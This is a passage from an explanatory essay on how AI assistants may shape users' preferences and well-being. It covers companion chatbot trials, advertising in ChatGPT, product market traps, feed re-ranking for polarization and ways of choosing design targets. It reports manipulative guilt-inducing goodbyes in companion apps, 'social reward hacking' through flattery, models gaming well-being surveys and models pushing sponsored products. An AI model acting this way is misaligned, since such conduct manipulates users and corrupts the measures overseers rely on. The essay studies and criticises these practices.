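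The participants were also unusual. Less than 1% of the people invited completed the experiment, and all of them were willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week. People who depend on it to stay in touch with distant relatives may have refused. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) note in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* that most research on the effects of social media comes from the United States and Western Europe, and they plan a global field experiment to find out whether the effects differ elsewhere.

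People may keep using a product that does them little good because everyone they know uses it. Sunstein (2026) reports in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* that people would pay far less to use social media than they would demand to give it up, and argues that many would be better off if people in general used it less. An experiment that removes one person's account while their friends stay online would miss most of that benefit.

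A designer who took well-being seriously might also spend less effort on improving feeds. The World Happiness Report (2026) found that, across 47 countries, the difference in life satisfaction between students with a low and a high sense of belonging at school was six times as large as the difference between heavy and light users of social media. These are correlations, and happier students may find it easier to feel that they belong. But they give some reason to think an assistant would help Lena more by getting her to a choir than by showing her better clips.

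### Companion chatbots and loneliness

Facebook at least connects people to other people, whereas a companion chatbot such as Replika can provide conversation and affection without involving anyone else. A user may feel less lonely after each conversation and still end up with fewer friends.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested whether this happens over three weeks. Participants either chatted with Replika or played word games every day. The researchers found no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants and that, four weeks after it ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. This counts against treating companion chatbots as inherently addictive. But a simple comparison of two groups of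 about 90 people would usually miss an effect smaller than 0.3 standard deviations, five times the effect of leaving Facebook in 2020.

The larger ChatGPT trial in which Shi and colleagues found a shift in preferences towards AI also measured loneliness and dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) compared text with voice, and personal conversations with non-personal and open-ended ones. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence on the chatbot. Non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence among heavy users. Voice initially seemed to protect people from loneliness and dependence better than text, but the advantage shrank at high levels of use.

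People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whatever the format or topic. The researchers assigned the format and topic but let participants choose how much to use it, so heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use it more. In the personal conversations, loneliness and dependence moved in opposite directions, so a designer can't treat them as one target.

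*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, which the study attributes to less interaction with other people. Critics of companion chatbots fear this pattern, but nobody assigned these people to use or avoid the platform. A divorce or a move to another city could have left someone both unhappy and more interested in a companion. The researchers tried to correct statistically for the 63% who didn't answer the second survey, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people dropped out.

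Some of the harm may come from how companies design AI companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used manipulative tactics when users tried to say goodbye. These apps made users feel guilty for leaving, hinted that users would miss out on something, or described physically holding them back. The tactics significantly increased engagement. A company could remove them without deciding whether human friendship is better than AI companionship.

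### Alignment within a relationship

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues propose a broader standard, "socioaffective alignment", in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025). It concerns how an AI system behaves within the social and psychological relationship it forms with a user, where each influences the other. An assistant could follow all of Lena's instructions and still fail this standard if the relationship changed what she asked for in ways that harmed her.

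Kirk and colleagues describe one such failure as "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues, such as affection or flattery, to get longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. The guilt-inducing goodbyes are a simple example.

They base their account on psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (close connections with others). These needs can conflict. An AI companion that comforts a grieving man every night may help him now but make him less likely to call his brother. One that refuses to talk until he has called his brother disregards his autonomy. Because autonomy is itself one of the needs, a designer who accepts this standard has to count any harm steering does to autonomy as harm to well-being. The standard doesn't include weights for these needs, however, so designers still have to decide how much of the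 man's comfort to give up to keep him in touch with his brother.

Chinese regulators have turned similar concerns into rules. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft for AI services that simulate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. The draft barred providers from designing these services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It required providers to watch for signs of extreme emotion or dependence and intervene, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. Rules on these services took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents as the date approached.

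The requirement to let users leave would prohibit many manipulative goodbyes, and a regulator could check it without measuring anyone's well-being. The two-hour reminder is equally easy to check, but a housebound woman who talks to an AI companion for three hours would get the same message as a teenager who does so instead of seeing his friends. To tell them apart, a provider would have to monitor their emotions closely, and it could use the same information to keep them talking.

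### Can a survey answer serve as a target?

Most of these studies rely on what people report about themselves, and people may judge their lives against their expectations. Let W stand for how good Lena's evenings are, E for how good she expects them to be, and R for her answer to a survey. A simple model is

R = 5 + (W − E)

| Situation | W | E | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choir | 6 | 6 | 5 |
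| First months in the choir | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| After she gets used to it | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| No choir, but lower expectations | 6 | 4 | 7 |

Once Lena gets used to the choir, her answer returns to 5, although her evenings are still better than before. A researcher who relied on the survey would conclude that the benefit had disappeared. Hedonists might agree, if she no longer feels any better. Researchers can check whether she has changed how she uses the scale by asking her, in January and again in June, to rate the same written description of someone else's evenings. If her rating falls, her standards have probably risen.

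A control group helps if expectations change equally in both groups, but they may not. People who give up Facebook may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. In the 2020 experiment, Allcott and colleagues had the control group deactivate for a week too, so that everyone knew they were in a deactivation study. This was meant to limit the problem, but they couldn't completely rule it out. Surveys without random assignment are even less reliable. In the same data, standard non-experimental methods gave estimates that were wrong in unpredictable directions.

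Short trials can also miss effects that build up slowly. Within a few weeks, someone may not yet lose a friend through neglect, and may feel the discomfort of changing a habit but not the later benefit. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports two trials designed to separate the effects of repeated exposure from those of a first impression. One gave 2,028 people 21 sessions with an AI over four weeks. The other gave 1,506 people a single session and surveyed them a month later. The researchers also adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how strongly the AI sought a relationship, so they could test whether the effects depend on the intensity of this behaviour as well as on repetition. A month is still short compared with the years that some people may spend with an AI companion.

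Training creates a further problem, because the system can influence the answers that researchers use to judge it. In the last row of the table, the assistant gets Lena to expect less, which raises her answer as much as the choir first did. The concert-goer's assistant similarly made him content with recordings. Lena's assistant might also learn to ask about her week just after a cheerful conversation, or to remind her of the one good evening before she answers. Reported well-being is a kind of approval, and Williams and Carroll found that chat models trained on simulated users' approval learnt manipulative tactics.

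Designers could add measures that are harder to inflate through conversation, such as sleep or time with friends. An assistant can game these measures too, for example by arranging many brief meetings that nobody enjoys. Keeping some measurements out of training is safer. Independent researchers could survey Lena at times the assistant can't predict, compare her answers with her health and friendships, and tell the company only whether the product is helping users overall. But if the company tests fifty versions of the assistant and keeps the one that scores best on the survey, it is again selecting for whatever raises the answers.

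## Whose interests should count besides the user's?

All the targets so far concern only Lena's minutes, verdicts or well-being. But changing her tastes also affects other people. The company earns more if she loves clips, the choir gains a singer if she loves singing, and either taste affects how often her friends see her. Anyone choosing a target has to either justify leaving these people out or decide how much weight each person gets.

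### Who gains from Lena's evenings

At least six parties can have a stake in a changed preference: the user, the developer, its advertisers, people close to the user, other users and the public. The table lists the likely effects of the four policies, assuming the assistant is free and the developer sells advertising.

| Policy | Lena's well-being | Who else gains | Who else loses |
|---|---|---|---|
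| A: short clips | 5 | The company and its advertisers, who get 90 minutes of her attention | Friends and family who used to spend evenings with her; other users who take up clips to keep up with their friends |
| B: brief news digest | 6 | Friends, since most of her evening is free; the public, if she votes with better information | The company; news publishers, if she no longer visits their sites |
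| C: language study | 6 | Language schools that advertise; Italian speakers she gets to know | Friends, if she studies instead of seeing them |
| D: choir | 8 | The choir and its audience | The company; anyone who relied on her being at home on rehearsal nights |

Publishers already complain about the loss in the second row. AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* (2026) reports that some have seen major falls in traffic as people turn to AI search.

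Only some losses give someone a reasonable complaint. If Lena joins the choir, an advertiser loses the chance to show her ads for holidays, but it had no claim on her attention. Her father has a stronger complaint if she stops calling in the evening and he can't manage his medicines alone. So someone has to decide which gains and losses matter morally before using them to decide what the assistant should do.

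### Should an assistant be loyal only to its user?

A simple answer is that the assistant should serve Lena as a lawyer serves a client. Lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to put someone else's interests before their own. They owe that person loyalty, care and confidentiality. For example, a lawyer who recommends a surveyor to a client may not secretly take a commission from the surveyor.

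The law imposes these duties because clients reveal a great deal, depend on expertise they lack, and can't easily check the advice. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries", which would owe their users similar duties. The reasoning fits chat assistants well. Lena may tell her assistant things she wouldn't tell a lawyer, and she can't see what it tells other people.

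Lina Khan and David Pozen, also legal scholars, objected in 2019 that company directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If a company depends on advertising, a serious duty to users would conflict with its business model, and a weak duty would change little except to make the company look trustworthy. Clients pay their lawyers, but a free assistant is funded by people who want to influence its users. Defenders of the fiduciary view can reply that this is a reason to change the business model, but they then concede that a duty of loyalty won't do much unless companies also change how they make money.

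Loyalty also leaves open what Lena's interests are. A loyal assistant could follow her January preferences, the preferences she would have on reflection, or its best estimate of her well-being, and these lead to different policies. And loyalty must have limits, just as a lawyer may not help a client commit fraud, however much the client would gain.

### Balancing the user, the developer and society

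In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue that alignment involves four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. Most of them worked at Google, which makes assistants. They consider an assistant aligned with its user if it benefits the user when asked to, and in the way the user expects. That counts against steering Lena into a choir she never asked about. But they also think assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal", because helping a user can harm other people.

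They say an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense. They list six such failures, which the table illustrates with invented cases.

| Favoured | At the expense of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | The user | An assistant trained to get high ratings flatters Lena into giving them |
| The assistant | Society | The same assistant passes on exciting rumours, which users repeat |
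| The user | Society | It reserves Lena a place on every free evening course so that she can decide later, and other people find the courses full |
| The developer | The user | It cultivates her taste for clips to sell advertising |
| The developer | Society | It shows users angry posts about a local minority because angry users stay longer |
| Society | The user | It pressures her into the choir because the city wants better concerts |

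They add two cases in which the assistant harms the user or society without benefiting anyone, for example by breaking down.

The list leaves out an assistant that favours the user at the developer's expense. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that such an assistant might be aligned but not commercially viable. So although the developer is one of the four parties, its profits don't have the same standing as the claims of users and society. Profits matter mainly because nobody would build the assistant without some income.

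The answer then depends on what "disproportionately" means. Gabriel and colleagues want principles from fair public deliberation to define what is proportionate. They don't think adding up benefits and harms can settle it, partly because people have rights. For example, if Lena asks the assistant whether her friend is ill, and it knows the answer from the friend's messages, it shouldn't weigh her curiosity against the friend's privacy.

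Gabriel and colleagues admit that current practice falls short of this. Developers often choose the principles privately, and paid raters may shape how a model treats people quite unlike themselves. Gabriel and colleagues also expect commercial pressure to produce assistants that please users and keep them dependent but do less for their well-being than they could. They warn that developers may neglect people who don't use the assistant, especially when the harm to each person is small. Until a fair procedure exists, their account works best as a checklist for finding bad cases.

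### Advertising inside ChatGPT

Advertising tests both views, because a third party pays to influence the person the assistant is supposed to help. ChatGPT's advertising pilot started in February 2026, according to Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. On 21 October, the company's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (2026) reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, that adverts would now be available in 89 countries, and that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users.

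ChatGPT shows adverts only on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that people can avoid them by paying for a more expensive plan or, on the Free plan, by accepting fewer messages a day. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* (2026) reports that OpenAI matches adverts to what a person is asking and, unless they turn off personalisation, to signals from their wider use of ChatGPT. Advertisers can also upload email addresses or phone numbers to reach particular customers.

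In its advertising principles, OpenAI promises that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that they are always separate and clearly labelled, and that it never sells users' conversations to advertisers. Its head of monetisation, Benji Shomair, ranked the company's priorities as user trust, then user value, then advertiser value, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* (2026).

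If OpenAI keeps these promises, the fiduciary view gives no decisive reason to object to the adverts. A lawyer can hang a poster for a surveyor in the waiting room as long as it doesn't affect her advice. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that labels on adverts don't help users check whether the answers favour a product, because users have no access to the training data or fine-tuning. An outsider could compare answers on the free and paid plans, but would find no difference if the same biased model produced both.

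The answers could also become biased without anyone intending it. In most ChatGPT campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or for results such as purchases, according to Digiday. Suppose OpenAI tested several versions of the model and kept the one that earned most. That version might talk about evenings out in a way that makes people want to buy tickets, even if no advertiser had any contact with the model. Simulated recommenders learnt to change their users in the same way, but there is no public evidence that this has happened in ChatGPT. To keep its promise, OpenAI would have to ignore advertising revenue when choosing models, as well as keep adverts out of the answers.

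The broader account can include benefits to other users, which loyalty to one user leaves out. OpenAI argues that advertising pays for access for people who can't afford a subscription. That access is a real benefit, and Gabriel and colleagues want the technology to stay widely accessible. But the same people bear the drawback, since subscribers get an assistant without adverts while poorer users get one that operates alongside a conflict of interest. Whether the trade-off is proportionate depends on how much the adverts change what those users buy and want, which outsiders can't yet measure.

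The conflict is more direct in a newer format, "Sponsored Agents", which OpenAI began testing in September. Its announcement, *Reimagining advertising with AI* (2026), describes them as agents that people can talk to after clicking on an advert. AdExchanger reports that the brand decides what information the agent draws on. People don't expect a salesperson to be loyal to the customer, so a sponsored agent needn't betray anyone, provided that people notice they are now talking to a seller rather than their adviser. A seller that can converse may be much more effective than a static advert. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people chose sponsored titles far more often with a chatbot that promoted them than with a search page. That chatbot hid its purpose, though, and the effect of an open salesperson could be smaller.

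Other companies build their own assistants on top of existing models, and those models seem to promote whatever the company wants. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an experiment with 23 leading models in which most recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative, even though their instructions only gently encouraged it. In the paper's own tests, a short request from the user for a comparison table defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A traveller who sees both prices side by side can act on her existing preference for the cheaper flight. The remedy helps only people who think to ask, and it would help Lena less, because a table of evening activities can't correct a taste for clips that the assistant has cultivated over five months.

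### When each user gains and everyone loses

Even a company that solved all these conflicts and served each user loyally could leave its users worse off, because one person's use of a product can change how others fare without it.

Imagine that Lena's friends arrange their evenings in an app. If nobody used it, she would rate her social life 6 out of 10. If her friends use it and she doesn't, she misses their plans and rates it 2. If she joins them, she rates it 4. Two measures of the app's value then disagree:

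Value of having access = 4 − 2 = 2

Value of the app's existence = 4 − 6 = −2

An assistant that considers only Lena's interests will recommend the app, and so will each of her friends' assistants. She would endorse the advice on reflection, because she is better off using the app as long as her friends do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call this a product market trap, in which many people use a product they would prefer did not exist.

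They looked for such traps on TikTok and Instagram in a study of more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money a student would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. Students were told that an amount would later be drawn at random and offered only to those whose answers implied they would accept it. They had no reason to exaggerate, because asking for too much could lose them a deal they wanted. The researchers then asked how much a student would need if all the other participating students at their university were also asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to receive, for all the participants at their university to deactivate, themselves included.

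The averages below are the updated figures from Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*.

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to leave while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs if the other participants are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount a user would pay for all participants to leave | $24 | $6 |
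| The same amount, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |

By the usual measure, TikTok is worth $55 a month to the average user, yet the same users would pay $24 for all of them to give it up together. Non-users would pay even more, and 83% of them would pay something. Among users who wanted the platform gone, the most common reason given for staying was fear of missing out. The researchers found no sign that users were trapped in this way by map apps, which only 5% of students would rather live without.

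The results depend on students taking the final offer seriously. In an earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) explain that they promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. Students put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less. A month off is also different from abolition. Although 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform when they priced a month off for everyone, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. College students may also care more than most people about what their friends are doing.

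The trap gives companies another way to steer what people want. A company can make people want its product by making the product better or by making life without it worse. Bursztyn and colleagues mention the green bubbles that mark messages from people without iPhones, which can embarrass teenagers into wanting an iPhone. An app that told Lena every evening what her friends were doing without her would work the same way.

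An assistant that persuaded only Lena to leave the app would make her worse off, lowering her score from 4 to 2. It could instead ask whether she would leave if ten of her friends did, put the same question to them through their own assistants, and act only once enough people had agreed. Everyone's score could then rise to 6 without anyone's preferences having to change. Coordination can't help everyone, though, because a friend who values the app for itself would lose something when the others left.

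### Steering people for the public good

Some public problems depend more directly on what people want and how they feel. A city might want its residents to prefer trains to cars, and a democracy works better if its citizens don't hate each other. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) report the clearest experiment on this kind of steering in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a preprint whose journal version appeared in 2025.

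The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans who used X, and 1,256 completed the study in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It flagged posts with at least four of them. Before the intervention, flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

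After three days with the normal feed, the researchers changed some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91% compared with a control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards people in the other party before and after, from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

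| Change to the feed | Change in warmth compared with control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in American polarisation, but removing nearly all the flagged posts moved people by only about two points on a 100-point scale, and both intervals come close to zero. The researchers took the final measurement the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the change would last. They also measured feelings, and someone can feel a little warmer towards Republicans without wanting anything different. Still, the study is better evidence than the Facebook experiments that a feed's content can affect how people feel about each other.

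One argument for using such a system is that a platform has to order posts somehow, and if ranking for engagement makes people more hostile, keeping that ranking also has a political effect. Other people get most of the benefit when a user becomes less hostile, so users may not ask for the system, just as few drivers would buy a cleaner engine only to protect their neighbours' health. The system might not reduce engagement much either. The experiment found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes, although a larger study might detect small differences.

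Critics can object that the goal is less neutral than it sounds. Nearly everyone opposes political violence, but opposing cooperation with the other party is an ordinary political position and sometimes an admirable one. American abolitionists who refused to compromise with slaveholders in the 1850s would have scored badly on this feature. Requiring a post to show four of the eight features protects posts that show only this one, but someone still chose the features and the threshold. Calmer feelings can also favour whoever is in power, since anger at a government helps its opponents win elections.

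The two halves of the experiment also show that the same tool can work in either direction. A company that can quietly make its users 2 points warmer towards a party can probably make them 2 points colder, and a government could order it to. Even a small shift matters in a close election. Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience. They had agreed to take part in a study, whereas ordinary users may never learn that the ranking has changed.

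Public disclosure would answer part of this objection. A platform could publish its list of features, let outside researchers test it and let users turn the re-ranking off. If many users did turn it off, the public benefit would shrink, but the company would learn that fewer people shared its aim than it had thought. Narrower aims are also easier to defend. Demoting calls for violence, unlike demoting opposition to compromise, relies on a value that most people hold.

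Successful steering can also do harm by making people's lives more alike. If an assistant persuaded all of its ten million users that singing was the best way to spend an evening, chess clubs would close as choirs flourished. People would also lose the chance to learn from their neighbours that another way of life might suit them better. John Stuart Mill valued "experiments in living" partly for this reason. A designer could avoid some of this loss by aiming at a general result, such as seeing other people more often, and letting users differ in how they reach it.

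### Who should choose the target?

If these interests conflict, someone needs a way to decide between them. The options include letting each user choose, using a democratic procedure, setting limits based on rights, and adding up the benefits.

The simplest option is to let each user choose. Lena could choose in January whether her assistant should aim at her reflective preferences, her health or just her amusement. Gârbacea (2026) defends a version of this in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. Developers usually train models on the pooled judgements of many raters, so if 60% of them like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct with everyone. Gârbacea would rather have models learn what each person wants, within safety limits that apply to all. She acknowledges that personalisation can trap people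 in filter bubbles, lock in their values and make manipulation easier, but thinks these limits can keep the risks manageable.

This works well for tone or level of detail, where Lena's choice barely affects anyone else. It can't free her from a collective trap, because each user in the trap is already making the best choice available. It also doesn't protect her father or the people her assistant outbids for places on a course.

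A democratic procedure can deal with effects on others. Gabriel and colleagues suggest methods such as public deliberation and asking representative samples of people which values a model should follow. But voting doesn't always produce a clear answer. Suppose Lena and two neighbours have to choose one activity for a shared community assistant to promote:

- Lena prefers Italian to the choir, and the choir to the digest.
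- Omar prefers the choir to the digest, and the digest to Italian.
- Ines prefers the digest to Italian, and Italian to the choir.

Two of the three prefer Italian to the choir, two prefer the choir to the digest, and two prefer the digest to Italian. Whichever activity they pick, a majority would rather have another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can always give a consistent group ranking and also meet a few conditions that seem fair, such as not letting one person dictate the result. Gârbacea notes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to the way developers train language models, but concludes from it that no way of combining different preferences is free of value judgements.

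A majority can also impose its tastes on a minority, and a company that carries adverts in 89 countries has no obvious electorate. These are reasons to vote on rules rather than tastes. Citizens can reasonably decide whether assistants may carry advertising aimed at children, but they have much less reason to vote on whether Lena should sing.

Rights set limits that neither a majority nor a company may cross. They could protect people from deception, exposure of their private messages and political steering they haven't been told about. With such rights, nobody has to calculate whether a lie to Lena would benefit enough other people. But rights don't determine which of the permitted policies to choose. All four of Lena's policies could respect everyone's rights if the assistant were honest about what it was doing. People also disagree about which rights exist, so there must be some procedure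 for deciding which ones to recognize.

Finally, aggregation adds up what everyone gains and loses. It counts people who don't use the product, and it always gives an answer if someone can measure well-being on one scale. But it can allow heavy losses for a few for the sake of small gains for many, just as minimising average travel time can leave some drivers with longer journeys.

For example, suppose 90 people in a town use an assistant and another 10, who are housebound, don't. At present, the users' well-being is 6 out of 10 and the housebound people's is 4. The assistant's makers can encourage users to join choirs or to visit people they know. If users join choirs, those who used to visit housebound neighbours stop doing so.

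| | Each of 90 users | Each of 10 housebound people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 | 4 | 580 |
| Encourage choirs | 8 | 2 | 740 |
| Encourage visits | 7 | 6 | 690 |

Choirs produce the larger total, 740 to 690. Visits are better under a rule that gives priority to whoever is worst off, because the lowest score is then 6 instead of 2. A right not to be deceived or coerced doesn't determine which is better, since the housebound people have no right to their neighbours' company.

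The worst-off rule can also be extreme. Under it, raising the housebound people from 4 to 4.1 and doing nothing for anyone else would be better than leaving them at 4 and raising all 90 users to 8. A compromise is to give extra weight to the well-being of people who are badly off. If each point for a housebound person counts k times as much as a point for a user, choirs score 720 + 20k and visits score 630 + 60k, so visits score higher when k is above 2.25. People who agree that the housebound deserve priority could still disagree about whether k should be that high.

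The assistant's makers may never face this question. If they survey only their users, they will find that choirs raise well-being from 6 to 8 and visits raise it only to 7, but they will have no data on the ten people who no longer get visitors.
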